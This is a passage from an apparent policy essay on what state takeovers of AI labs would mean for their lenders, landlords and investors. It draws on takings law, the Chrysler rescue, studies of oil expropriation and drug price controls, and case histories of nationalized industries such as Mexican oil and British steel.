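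A government purchase of a lab's shares would not fully protect its lenders and landlords. An owner is not normally liable for a company's debts, so the government could stop funding the lab and let it go bankrupt. A bankrupt company can get out of its leases, and the landlord's claim for future rent on real property is then limited to between one and three years' rent. For a 20-year lease that has just started, the limit is three years. This helps explain why SB Energy wanted Nvidia's guarantee, and why so little could be borrowed against a lab's promise alone to pay 20 years' rent.

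The June order against Anthropic showed a milder version of the same gap. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to the two models.

### What happens to a loan against chips

Lenders have one ruling clearly in their favor. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), companies that had supplied materials to a Navy boatbuilder held liens under Maine law, which gave them a claim on the unfinished boats until the builder paid them. When the builder defaulted, the government took the hulls, and the liens became worthless because nobody can foreclose on the federal government without its consent. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had taken the liens and had to pay for their value.

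For a chip-backed loan, this means that the government cannot seize the chips and ignore the lender. In an ordinary taking the court's award replaces the chips as security, and the lender gets paid before the owner. Let *L* be the loan as a fraction of the chips' value and *a* the award as a fraction of the same value. Then

lender's recovery = min(1, *a*/*L*), and owner's recovery = max(0, (*a* − *L*)/(1 − *L*)).

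If a loan covers 80% of an asset's value and the compensation award covers 90%, the lender is repaid in full and the owner loses half of its stake. If the award covers 70%, the lender recovers 87.5% of the loan and the owner gets nothing. Because the owner's stake absorbs losses first, developers would withdraw well before their lenders did.

But the lien covers only the chips. Lenders to data centers mostly expect repayment from a contract, and would need to sell the chips only if the contract failed. If the state ended the lab's products and the rent stopped, the lender would still have its lien, so *Armstrong* would not help. Its loss on the contract would be like Omnia's.

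The lender's loss would then depend on what the chips sold for. Companies assume their chips last five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry argues they last three or four. FactSet found that rents and second-hand prices were holding up well even for chips that Nvidia launched three to six years ago, partly because compute is scarce. A takeover that closed several labs' products could end that scarcity by leaving many chips without paying customers, unless the state used them all. The next table assumes that the borrower takes a loan for 80% of the chips' cost and repays it evenly over five years.

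| Contract fails after | Loan still owed, % of original chip cost | Lender recovers if chips lose 20% a year | If they lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64 | 100% | 94% |
| 2 years | 48 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 years | 32 | 100% | 68% |
| 4 years | 16 | 100% | 81% |

Even in the bad case, the lender gets back at least two-thirds of what it is owed, on top of the payments it has already received. It would do much worse if most of the principal were due at the end of the loan.

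### What bondholders made of the Chrysler rescue

The government can use bankruptcy to reorganize a company without taking its property by eminent domain. In 2009 the US Treasury financed the sale of the carmaker Chrysler's main assets to a new company. Lenders whose $6.9 billion in loans was secured by almost all of Chrysler's property received $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar. The union's health fund for retired workers had an unsecured claim of roughly $10 billion and received 55% of the new company and a $4.6 billion note.

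Critics said that the government had pushed a politically favored creditor ahead of lenders with a better legal claim. Defenders answered that the lenders got more than they would have in a liquidation, which Chrysler's adviser valued at no more than $1.2 billion. They also said that the union's share came from the Treasury's own money. The courts approved the sale within weeks. The Supreme Court later set aside the appeals court's ruling because the dispute was over, so the case left little binding law.

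If investors thought lenders' rights had weakened, the bonds of other companies with strong unions should have fallen. *The Chrysler Effect* (2014), by Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton, found instead that bondholders of unionized companies reacted positively, which Anginer and Warburton took to mean that investors now expected the government to support such companies. *The Role of Government in the Labor–Creditor Relationship* (2015), by Bradley Blaylock, Alexander Edwards and Jared Stanfield, found nearly the opposite. Bonds in more unionized industries had lower returns around the events, and their yields rose.

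Both results could be partly right, because a bond's price reflects both the chance of failure and what its holder gets after one. The rescue made investors think that the government would let fewer unionized companies fail, and that creditors would do worse in a failure. Which effect is larger can depend on the dates and companies a researcher chooses. Both studies compare unionized companies with the rest, so a loss of confidence that affected every company equally would not show up in either. Also, most corporate bonds are unsecured, while the Chrysler lenders who complained had security.

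In an AI lab's bankruptcy, researchers and chip suppliers would probably take the place the union held at Chrysler. A state-owned lab would need both to keep working, but it would have less need of the lenders who had financed its existing buildings. Those lenders could expect the state to be strict with them and more generous to researchers and suppliers. The Chrysler lenders recovered 29 cents on the dollar, well below any figure in the chip table, but they had lent to a carmaker in the worst recession for decades, and their collateral had little value outside the company.

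### Rough recovery shares

The ranges below are judgments based on these rulings and contracts, not measurements. They assume a single-site company with a loan of 80% of its value, and they leave out Sanders's tax.

| Form of state involvement | Lab's shareholders | Data center's owner | Data center's lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takeover with products kept | 60–100% | 90–100% | 100% |
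| Takeover with products ended | 60–100% | 0–100% | 65–100% |
| Takeover including data centers | 60–100% | 50–100% | 95–100% |
| State direction without ownership | 20–100% | 0–100% | 65–100% |

The low end of the first row reflects a gift of 5% of the lab. The 60% for shareholders accounts for a slow award and a dispute over value. Shareholders could recover much less in a rescue of a failing lab.

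Shareholders recover the least in the bottom row because the government does not have to buy anything. Courts may treat a regulation as a taking if it goes too far. They consider the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the kind of government action, but they rarely find for the owner unless almost all the value has gone. A permanent ban on a lab's new models could cost its shareholders more than a purchase of the whole company, and they would probably have to bear most of that loss themselves.

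If the chance of nationalization is 10% a year, shareholders who expect to recover 60% of their investment would require a return 4 points higher, and lenders who expect to recover 95% would charge half a point more interest. A building that costs 14% a year to hold would then cost about 14.5%, which reduces the number worth building by 3% to 4% at an elasticity of 1. If lenders feared that the labs' products would be discontinued and expected to recover only 65%, they would need an extra 3.5 points instead of half a point. Many of these projects could not pay that out of a rent fixed for 20 years, so the developer would have to find a guarantor like Nvidia or leave the site empty.

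## Statistical studies of investment under threat of state intervention

The number of data centers that a lender's extra charge would stop depends on how strongly investment responds to the cost of capital (its elasticity). The estimates used so far come from tax changes rather than threats of seizure. Economists have also studied how companies invested when a government might take their property or control their prices. Most of these studies are about oil, where seizures have been common, and a few are about drug research and Chinese technology start-ups. None of them covers AI labs, so each result needs adjusting before it can apply to a data center.

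### Oil drilling where ownership is insecure

Bohn and Deacon (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, found that oil companies usually pump more slowly when their ownership is insecure. A company has to pay for wells and equipment before it can sell any oil, and companies that fear expropriation buy less of both. Economists had long assumed that a threatened owner would pump faster, to sell as much as possible before losing the field.

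Bohn and Deacon's 1997 working paper models expropriation as a total loss for the investor. They could not observe the yearly chance of expropriation, so they built an index of ownership security from political data. Using 3,225 yearly observations of countries, they estimated how the national investment rate varied with the type of government and the record of revolutions, assassinations and purges, controlling for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their national output than monarchies, a gap equal to about half the average investment rate.

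They then compared drilling across countries, using the share of wells that struck oil to account for geology. A country one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more secure than another drilled 46% more wells a year and pumped about 25% more oil relative to its reserves.

The index differs a lot between countries but changes little within each one. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, they found no significant effect on drilling. Allowing for differences between continents cut the estimate by a third. Some of the 46% may therefore reflect other advantages of stable countries, such as better roads or more engineers. That makes the estimate weak evidence about what happens when one country becomes riskier, as the United States would if it took over its AI labs.

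The older view, that oil producers pump faster when their ownership risk rises, also held in Iran, Iraq and Oman. An AI lab could similarly use its existing chips to sell as much as possible while ordering fewer new ones.

### Two sides of the same oil basin

Oil basins often cross national borders, so companies on either side face similar geology but different governments. Cust and Harding (2017), in *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration*, used this to separate the effect of politics from that of geology. They counted the exploration wells that companies drilled between 1966 and 2010 within 10 kilometers of borders that had not moved since 1965, and ranked each pair of neighbors by their earlier record on political rights.

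Counting only 100-meter strips where companies had drilled, an earlier version of Cust and Harding (2020) found an average of 4.1 wells on the worse-governed side of a border and 5.6 on the better-governed side, or 36% more. Other versions of the same calculation gave 18% to 40%. The difference was 49% to 71% with other measures of government, and about 75% when strips without drilling were included. The published version covers 88 countries and estimates more than twice as much drilling on the better-governed side. All of these estimates show more drilling under better government, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the sample and the method.

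Geology does not seem to explain the gap. Wells on the two sides were equally likely to find oil, and random points on a map were no more likely to land in an oil basin on the better-governed side. In the Albert Rift, on the border between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, companies drilled more than 60 wells on the Ugandan side from 2002, while the Congolese side had none.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from fear of seizure, because political rights are correlated with many other things that matter to an oil company. The closest measure to expropriation risk is how far other institutions constrain a country's ruler. Alone, it is associated with 71% more drilling, but its separate effect fell to between 12% and 16% when Cust and Harding added a broader measure of democracy or autocracy. A government can also cause a gap by refusing to let companies drill, as Mexico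 did when it banned foreign oil companies from 1938 to 2013.

Companies that avoid one side of a border may drill on the other side instead, so the gap in drilling between the two sides can exaggerate the loss. Cust and Harding calculate that companies chose the better side 58% of the time. If wells would otherwise have been split evenly and companies moved some across the border, the worse side lost 16% of its wells and the region lost none. If the better side would have had the same number of wells anyway, the worse side lost 26%. Both kinds of loss matter to a government that wants compute at home, but only the second reduces the world's total.

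Evidence from rich countries, which matters most for American labs, is mixed. Cust and Harding compared drilling on either side of borders between high-income countries. When they ranked neighbors by political rights, they found no difference within 10 kilometers of the border, but 69% more drilling on the side with stronger rights within 250 kilometers, where the geology is less alike. They did find a difference close to the border when they ranked neighbors by constraints on the ruler. The six largest Western oil companies were more sensitive to government quality than state-owned or smaller companies. If the hyperscalers behave like those large listed companies, they might react more strongly than the average investor.

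### When governments seize oil, and how contracts adapt

Investors' fears depend on when governments actually seize assets. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied the oil industry worldwide from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The three economists reported in a VoxEU column that this held even when they compared each country with itself over time, which was not true of the drilling result.

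The data include 98 oil nationalizations in 42 countries, most of them in the 1970s and none between 1990 and 2005. Each of those countries nationalized about once every 20 years on average, a yearly hazard of 5%. The rate for all oil producers was lower, because the 42 countries exclude those that never nationalized. The clustering in the 1970s also makes the effect of oil prices hard to isolate, since many newly independent governments had other reasons to want control of their oil.

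The study shows that an average hazard can understate what investors expect to lose, though it does not measure investment. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $150 or $50, and the state seizes it 10% of the time when it is worth $150 and never when it is worth $50. The average hazard is 5%, but the expected loss without compensation is $7.50, which is 7.5% of the asset's average value. The average hazard would also understate expected losses for investors in a lab whose risk of takeover rose with its revenue.

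A contract could make seizure less tempting by giving the government a larger share when prices are high. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) examined 2,468 oil contracts in 38 countries, using an industry model to calculate what the government would receive at each oil price. Payments rose in nearly a straight line with the price, so a government could still gain a great deal by seizing a field when prices were high. Governments expropriated more often where the country had its own oil expertise or would face little penalty for seizing, and oil companies gave these governments less protection against falling prices.

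Stroebel and van Benthem count forced sales and surprise taxes as expropriation, along with outright seizure. In 2006, for example, Russia made Shell cut its share of the Sakhalin field from 55% to 27.5% for $7.5 billion, which observers considered far below market value. Their study covers only fields already in operation and leaves out investment, so it doesn't estimate how much less companies would build under threat of expropriation.

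OpenAI's proposed 5% stake, like most oil contracts, would give the government a fixed percentage. The government would gain $5 from each extra $100 of the company's value, and could gain up to $95 more by taking the rest of the company. A percentage that rose with profits would reduce the temptation to do so, but would also reduce the large gains that attract equity investors.

Companies also changed the timing of their deals. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) follows the oil industry back to 1960, when the companies' home governments could still deter seizures with a credible military threat. After that threat faded, expropriations increased and companies backloaded their contracts, so that more of the benefits came in later years. This fits the step-by-step investment in Thomas and Worrall's model. It is also the best evidence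 from oil that a change in takeover risk changed how companies behaved, although it concerns the timing of activity more than the total amount.

Few studies look at what happened after ownership changed hands. *Pushing One's Luck*, an exception, tracks legal ownership of petroleum in a panel of countries from 1867 to 2008. It reports that majority foreign ownership was associated with up to a quarter of a standard deviation more discoveries than majority domestic ownership. The ownership may not have caused the discoveries, because governments may have let foreign companies in when the prospects already looked good.

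### Drug research after a price-control threat

Drug companies are more like AI labs than oil companies are, because drug companies and AI labs both derive much of their value from research that has not yet earned a return and from staff who can leave. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Health Security Act, which investors expected to hold down drug prices. Congress abandoned it the next year. In *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*, Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2009) used this episode to test whether the threat of price regulation alone would reduce research.

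In a 2005 working paper, Golec and colleagues measured how each company's shares moved on news about the bill and found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to spend less on research than expected. They conservatively estimated the total reduction at $1.6 billion, about 12% of the roughly $13 billion a year that American drug companies were spending on research at the time.

A company's shares could have fallen on the same days for other reasons, such as pressure from insurers to lower prices. The method also compares companies with one another, so it would miss a cut that all of them made equally. Because the threat was to prices, not ownership, the results are a better guide to the effects of state direction than to those of a takeover.

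Golec and colleagues add that many small companies had raised money just before the bill appeared, and that research could have fallen much further if they had not. Anthropic's November share sale gave it a similar cash reserve. OpenAI, which has put off its listing until next year, would have to raise money while investors worried about a government takeover.

Health economists also typically estimate that each lasting 10% fall in expected American revenue leads to 2.5% to 15% fewer new drugs. At the same rates, an order that permanently cut a lab's expected revenue by a fifth would reduce its research by 5% to 30%. A lab would probably have to cut sooner than a drug company, because AI labs pay for compute largely out of current sales, while a drug may take a decade to earn anything.

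### Start-up funding after China's crackdown

China's government began a crackdown on its technology companies in late 2020, when it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. In February 2021 it issued antitrust guidelines for online platforms, and that year it also fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion, as converted in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*). In July it ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Alibaba's treatment was state direction, since its owners kept their shares. The tutoring rules were closer to a takeover that ends the products and pays the owners nothing.

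*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* compares markets that the platform guidelines covered with markets they did not, before and after the guidelines appeared. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide boom in venture capital. Venture investment and start-up entry fell in the covered markets relative to the others. A Platform Papers summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, emphasizes uncertainty about the rules as a reason and limits the conclusion to the short and medium run.

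Investment in Chinese technology as a whole did not fall that year. Start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. That included $8.8 billion of venture capital for chip companies, against $1.3 billion for American ones. The government wanted more of this kind of technology and fewer consumer apps (Fortune, 2021), so some investors may have moved their money from platforms to chips. Each dollar that moved would widen the gap between the two groups by two dollars without changing the total. The comparison is therefore good evidence that investors leave a threatened field, but much weaker evidence of how much they reduce their total investment.

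Later years are even harder to interpret because the state became a much larger venture investor. A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years found that government venture funds increased early-stage funding but seemed to discourage people from starting new firms, according to a post for ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute. A later fall in start-ups could therefore be due to state money as much as to the crackdown.

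Tutoring offers no comparable estimate. The new rules banned the for-profit business itself, so the response of investors to a higher risk hardly mattered.

### What carries over to chips and labs

A threat of takeover should usually discourage AI investment less than oil investment. An oil field cannot be moved and takes decades to pay back its investment, while chips lose half their value in about three years. Most oil seizures took place in countries whose courts gave owners little protection. By contrast, the owners of an American lab would probably recover at least 60% of its value, unless it was already failing. Researchers' freedom to resign discourages seizure, but it also lowers the value of a lab under threat of seizure, because its staff may leave before the takeover.

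The cost formula can adjust the oil results for two of these differences. Suppose an oil project costs as much to hold as a building that loses 4% of its value a year. A threat that raises the project's yearly cost from 14% to 19% of its value would raise the cost of a data center with 70% of its value in chips from 25.2% to 30.2%. In logarithms, the data center's increase is 0.59 times the oil project's, so at the same elasticity its fall in investment is also 0.59 times as large. The last column of the table also assumes that owners recover 60% of the value after a takeover, instead of nothing.

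| Oil result | Less drilling where ownership is less secure | Less data center investment, no compensation | With 60% compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbors, within 10 km, by political rights | None | None | None |
| Constraints on the ruler, separate effect | 11–14% | 6–8% | 3–4% |
| Cust and Harding, 2017 main estimate | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Deacon and Bohn, one standard deviation | 32% | 20% | 9% |
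| Cust and Harding, 2020 estimate | At least 50% | At least 34% | At least 16% |

The conversion assumes that investors in both industries respond equally to a given rise in cost, and that owners in the oil studies expected to recover nothing. If they expected to recover something, the figures in the last column are too low.

These results also come from comparing countries that differ in many ways. In the 2017 study, governments on opposite sides of a border differ on average by about 0.25 on a political-rights scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than the gap between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. One compensated takeover would probably change investors' view of the United States by less than that. But it would target AI directly, so AI investors could react more strongly than a national average suggests.

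If the state threatened AI companies but did not take them over, private investment in them might fall by anywhere from nothing to about a third. The lower half of that range is more plausible if courts award compensation. The drug estimate of 12% falls within the range, although it comes from a threat of price controls that lasted only about a year. If compute would otherwise triple every year, a one-time fall of a third would set it back by about four and a half months.

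The range does not apply to the growth rate *g′*, because these studies measure differences in the level of investment or changes over a few years. It also does not apply to a takeover that ends a lab's products, because none of the studies estimates what happens to investment after a government buys a growing business at a fair price and closes it.

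## Case histories of nationalized capital-intensive industries

Histories of single takeovers show how an industry's investment changed from year to year, which averages across many countries cannot do. Six well-known cases are American railroads (1917), Mexican oil (1938), French electricity (1946), British steel (1967), Chilean copper (1971) and Venezuelan oil (1976). All six industries kept selling their products after the takeover, so they are mainly evidence about a nationalization in which AI labs would do the same.

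Money amounts in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The figures for freight, France, Chile and Venezuela, and for Mexican output before 1937, are rounded national totals.

| Industry and measure | Before | Early years after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, capex, $ million | About 310 a year, 1915–17 | 938 approved for 1918; about 600 spent by November | 430–1,060 a year in the 1920s |
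| US railroads, freight, billion ton-miles | 366 (1916), 398 (1917) | 409 (1918), 367 (1919) | 414 (1920) |
| Mexican oil, wells drilled | 808 (1926), 84 (1936) | 31 (1938), 33 (1940) | 49 (1945), 127 (1950), 448 (1955) |
| Mexican oil, output, million barrels | 193 (1921), 33 (1932), 47 (1937) | 40 (1938), 45 (1940), 44 (1945) | 74 (1950), 92 (1955) |
| French electricity, output, terawatt-hours | 21 (1938), 23 (1946) | 33 (1950), 72 (1960) | 140 (1970), 400 (1990) |
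| British steel, capex, £ million | 55 (1964), 50 (1965), 60–70 (1966) | 73 (1967–68), 143 (1970–71), 311 (1974–75) | 619 planned (1976–77), 148 (1980–81), 269 (1986–87) |
| British steel, output, million tonnes | 27 (1965), 25 (1966) | 24.6 (1968–69), 25.1 (1970–71), 20.2 (1974–75) | 11.9 (1980–81), 11.7 (1986–87) |
| Chilean copper, output, thousand tonnes | 585 (1965), 692 (1970) | 717 (1972), 735 (1973) | 1,005 (1976), 1,588 (1990) |
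| Venezuelan oil, output, million barrels a day | 3.7 (1970), 2.4 (1975) | 2.4 (1976), 2.2 (1980) | 1.7 (1985), 3.5 (1998) |
| The same, around the 2002 break | 3.5 (1998), 3.1 (2001) | 2.6 (2003) | 2.7 (2013), 1.5 (2018), 0.6 (2020) |

British steel figures before 1967 cover the whole industry, and later figures cover the state company, which made most of the country's steel. The Mexican well counts for 1926 and 1936 come from a different series than the later counts.

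### Railroads, steel and electricity

The federal government took control of the American railroads in December 1917, after wartime traffic had jammed them. Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the lines without taking ownership and paid the owners a standard return. A March 1918 law set that return at the owners' average operating income over the previous three years.

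The new Railroad Administration approved about $938 million of capital spending for 1918, roughly three times as much as in any of the previous three years, according to the newspaper report *Railroads to Spend Billion*. It had spent about $600 million by the armistice in November, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. Healy (1954) notes in *Regularization of Capital Investment in Railroads* that by early 1920 freight cars cost about three times their prewar price.

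The Treasury advanced much of the money for the railroads' new spending, and the companies later had to repay a large part of it. The Treasury also covered a shortfall of $1,123.5 million over 26 months of operation, then spent $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the lines. Time reported these figures in the 1920s as the final estimates of the official in charge. The encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, U.S.* gives almost the same figure for the shortfall, $1.12 billion, but describes it as mostly additions and equipment. The official's estimate is the better guide because he was closing the accounts. The owners also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance, so some of the new spending may have come at the expense of upkeep, though they had a strong incentive to claim a high figure.

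The legal authority for this spending rested on the "necessity of war" and lapsed with the armistice. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads, wanted to keep control for longer than the 21 months the law allowed him after a peace treaty, which he thought was too short to plan and carry out improvements. The government returned the lines in March 1920. Orders for freight cars rose from 6,000 in January to almost 20,000 in March, which Healy attributes to heavy traffic, a car shortage and relief at the return to private control. By May, orders had fallen back to between 4,000 and 6,000 a month because the companies were losing money on operations. Private owners did not keep up investment without profits, and retained profits paid for over half of the railroads' investment in the 1920s.

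Britain's Labour government merged the country's largest steelmakers into the British Steel Corporation in July 1967. Capital spending was flat at first, then rose from £143 million in 1970–71 to £311 million in 1974–75, according to a ministerial answer in *Nationalised industries* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The corporation estimated that it spent more than £500 million the next year, and it planned a record £619 million for 1976–77 (Hansard, 1976). Retail prices rose about 2.5-fold between 1967 and 1976, so capital spending grew by about 15% a year after inflation.

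The corporation could not have paid for this out of profit. Over the five years to March 1975 it spent £1,076 million on capital and earned about £34 million in total, according to figures in Hansard (1975) that mix 1974 prices with current ones. Depreciation allowances supplied some cash, and the Treasury supplied most of the rest as loans and share capital.

British Steel invested in capacity that Britain turned out not to need. A 1973 plan aimed to raise capacity to more than 33 million tonnes by the end of the decade. But world demand for steel collapsed after 1974, and the corporation made only 11.9 million tonnes in 1980–81. In the six years to March 1985 it lost £4.8 billion and invested only £1.1 billion (Hansard 1988), so the state was spending far more on past losses than on new plant.

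In *Nationalised steel lost us a fortune and collapsed the industry*, Redwood (2026), a former Conservative minister, blames state ownership for the decline of British steel. He also describes closures under private owners this century, which he attributes largely to energy prices and carbon taxes. Tata Steel's *A history of positive response* lists other causes: Britain joined the tariff-free European market in 1973, the European Commission declared a "manifest crisis" in steel and imposed quotas in 1980, and a long strike hit the state-owned British Steel Corporation that year. But the history also describes chronic overmanning, which was partly the state's fault. The corporation recovered under state ownership, before its privatization in 1988. It lost £1,784 million in 1979–80 and made £178 million in 1986–87, with less than a third of the staff.

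France nationalized electricity in April 1946 by an almost unanimous vote. According to Finnegan's *Ministerial Control of Electricité de France*, Électricité de France combined over 600 firms. *Political Designs* describes how these firms had run separate networks on different frequencies and voltages. France gained from pooling these networks, and output also kept growing afterwards. It roughly tripled between 1946 and 1960 and had grown about seventeenfold by 1990.

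At first the state provided much of the money, with help from American Marshall aid. According to Frances Lynch, the Monnet Plan, France's postwar reconstruction program, assigned about 200 billion francs to modernizing coal and electricity, or 9% of an estimated 2,250 billion for 1947–50. Hooker (2023) reports in *Pricing power* that half the money for the later nuclear program came from EDF's own revenue and half from capital markets, where state backing lowered its interest rate. EDF connected more than 50 reactors between 1977 and the mid-1990s.

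Hooker, summarizing her own research, argues that control over prices mattered more than access to lenders. EDF kept prices low until 1968 to encourage demand, which left it short of cash for nuclear plants. It raised them from 1968 to 1973, so it needed to borrow less and lenders became more willing to lend. EDF could raise prices because French households had no other supplier.

### Oil and copper

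Mexico seized the oil industry in March 1938, after foreign companies refused to obey a Supreme Court ruling in a wage dispute. Britain boycotted Mexican oil, and exports fell from 23 million barrels in 1937 to 9 million in 1938. The new state company, Pemex, turned to the home market. Output did not return to its 1937 level until 1946.

*The Nationalized Oil Industry of Mexico* (Rippy 1957), which relies on figures that Pemex supplied, reports that the company earned 94% of its income between 1939 and 1950 from sales and got the other 6% from loans and credits. Pemex paid 27% of its income to the treasury over those years, a larger share than the roughly 18% it was investing in new wells and refineries by the mid-1950s. But the treasury also had to rescue the company with a subsidy of 60 million pesos in 1940.

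Of the $88.7 million of loans and credits, $82.7 million came from 1944 onward. Mexico settled with the American oil companies in 1942, and in 1943 it got a $10 million loan from the US Export-Import Bank for a refinery and the country's best oil field, Poza Rica. The US government then held back further credit until Mexico also settled with the British-owned Mexican Eagle.

*The Empire Struck Back*, a history of the 1938 Mexican oil expropriation, calculates that the main American company received $19.4 million for a Mexican business worth $19.2 million. Mexican Eagle received $43.6 million in 1938 value, though the stock market had valued the company at $12.2 million. Compensation cost Mexico a great deal, but it also restored the country's credit.

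Drilling in Mexico's oil industry rose from 33 wells in 1940 to 127 in 1950. But high output did not always mean healthy investment. Output in 1947 was the highest in 20 years, but it came from "the kind of forced pumping that runs wells dry", according to Time's *Mexico Oil Prospects*.

Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalize the large copper mines. President Salvador Allende then deducted $774 million of past "excess profits" from the compensation, which left the main owners, Anaconda and Kennecott, with nothing for their biggest mines. American and international lenders cut off most new credit, Kennecott went to European courts to claim Chilean copper, and many engineers and supervisors left. The copper price also fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1972. Output still rose a little each year, mainly because the companies and the Chilean state had begun a large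 expansion in the late 1960s.

Chile's military government, which overthrew Allende in 1973, kept the mines under state ownership but paid compensation, and lenders returned. The state company, Codelco, had to give its profits to the treasury and 10% of its export revenue to the armed forces, and it needed government approval to invest. Output from its mines roughly doubled between 1970 and 1990. Foreign companies built most of the new mines after that, under laws that gave them strong property rights, and by 2000 they produced about two-thirds of the country's copper. Investors came back after a seizure without compensation, as the theory's critics expect, but the largest private mine, Escondida, did not open until 1990.

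Venezuela took over its oil industry on January 1, 1976, and paid the companies about $1 billion, roughly book value. The companies had been cutting back for years. Their concessions were due to end in 1983, and a 1971 law required them to hand over their equipment then. Output fell by a third between 1970 and 1975, though the government also wanted to slow production to conserve the oil.

At first Venezuela's new state oil company, PDVSA, reversed the fall in investment. The nationalization law reserved 10% of export income for it, and capital spending rose several times over by the early 1980s. That spending did not raise output much, because OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, was limiting production and old fields were declining. In 1982 the government, short of foreign currency, took several billion dollars that PDVSA had saved for investment. Foreign companies returned as partners in the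 1990s, and output reached about 3.5 million barrels a day in 1998.

After a strike in 2002 and 2003, President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, roughly 40% of the staff, and spent much more of the company's cash on social programs. In 2007 his government demanded majority control of the foreign partners' projects, and ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left. PDVSA's debt grew from about $3 billion in 2006 to more than $40 billion in 2013, and the company defaulted in 2017. Low oil prices after 2014 and American sanctions from 2017 made the collapse worse, so the government's use of PDVSA's cash can't explain all of it. But output had failed to recover even when prices were very high before 2014.

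### Ownership or the three conditions

The state owned or controlled the enterprises in all six cases, but investment afterwards ranged from a boom to a collapse, so ownership alone cannot explain the results. Three financial conditions distinguish the cases better: whether the enterprise kept its sales revenue, whether it could borrow on the state's credit, and whether the treasury took its cash.

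| Case | Kept its sales? | State credit? | Treasury took its cash? | Investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | Yes | Yes | No, it covered losses | About doubled until the war ended |
| Mexican oil, 1938–43 | Lost most exports | Very little | Yes, but gave a subsidy | Very low |
| Mexican oil, 1944–55 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part | Rose strongly |
| French electricity | Yes | Yes | No | Rose for about four decades |
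| British steel | Yes | Yes | No, it covered losses | Rose until 1976–77, then fell by three-quarters |
| Chilean copper | Yes | Little until 1974 | Yes | Modest growth |
| Venezuelan oil, 1976–82 | Yes | Hardly needed | Partly; 10% of exports reserved | Rose several times over |
| Venezuelan oil, after 2002 | Yes | Yes, until 2017 | Yes, heavily | Too low to hold output |

The cleanest test compares two periods at the same state company, since the owner stays the same. Pemex drilled little until it could borrow and much more afterwards, though the easing of a Second World War shortage of drilling machinery at about the same time may explain part of the increase. PDVSA invested heavily while the law protected part of its revenue, and too little once the government spent that revenue. It borrowed more than $40 billion in the second period, so access to credit did not help much.

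British Steel met all three conditions, and its output still halved. The conditions explain how much a state enterprise invests, not whether it invests in the right things or whether customers want the product. A private steelmaker might have made the same mistake in 1973, but its lenders would probably have stopped it sooner. A national AI project might similarly keep buying one design of chip or data center after better ones became available.

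The effect of losing sales revenue is almost untested. Mexico lost about 60% of its export volume in a year but replaced most of those sales at home. No government in these cases closed the business and kept investing, so the cases give little guidance about a takeover that ended a lab's products. They suggest only that public money would have to replace the revenue, and that money might not last. Capital spending on the American railroads depended on an emergency law and lost its legal basis when the emergency ended.

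Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of the three conditions from each other and from those of wars, prices and geology. The pattern is consistent with the view that finance matters more than ownership, but one or two different cases would weaken it.

### What kinds of industry states take over

States do not choose which industries to nationalize at random, and this can distort before-and-after comparisons. Mexico's oil industry was declining before it was nationalized. Output fell every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water invaded the fields, and the capital invested in the industry dropped from $540 million in 1924 to $126 million in 1936. *The Empire Struck Back* argues that fear of the government did not cause the decline, because investment peaked after output did. The American companies risked expropriation partly because they had little left to lose. Comparing Pemex,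 the state oil company, with the industry of 1921 would therefore wrongly attribute the earlier decline to nationalization.

The same bias can make a nationalization look better than it was. EDF started in 1946, when France had barely recovered its prewar output, so almost any owner would have seen rapid growth. Chile nationalized its mines when an expansion was nearly finished, so the new output came under state ownership.

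Nationalizing an industry at a price peak makes state ownership look worse than it is, because prices and profits usually fall afterwards whoever owns it. Venezuela nationalized its oil two years after prices had quadrupled, which fits the statistical finding that governments nationalize oil most often when prices are high. If a government took over an AI lab just after a jump in the lab's revenue or capabilities, slower growth afterwards might reflect the end of an unusual year rather than the change in ownership.

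Comparing Mexico's oil industry with a similar one that stayed private removes some of the distortion. Between 1945 and 1955, oil output rose 7.7% a year in Mexico and 9.5% in Venezuela, where the industry was then private. Rippy still considered Mexico's rate impressive, given its growing home market and its difficulty in getting machinery. Venezuela also had much better fields, so the gap of nearly two points probably overstates how much nationalization slowed Mexico's output growth.

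Investors can react to a takeover years before it happens, so a comparison that starts just before the takeover misses some of the damage. Venezuelan oil output was about the same in 1976, the year of the takeover, as in 1975, but it had fallen by more than a third since 1970, partly because companies expected to lose their equipment.

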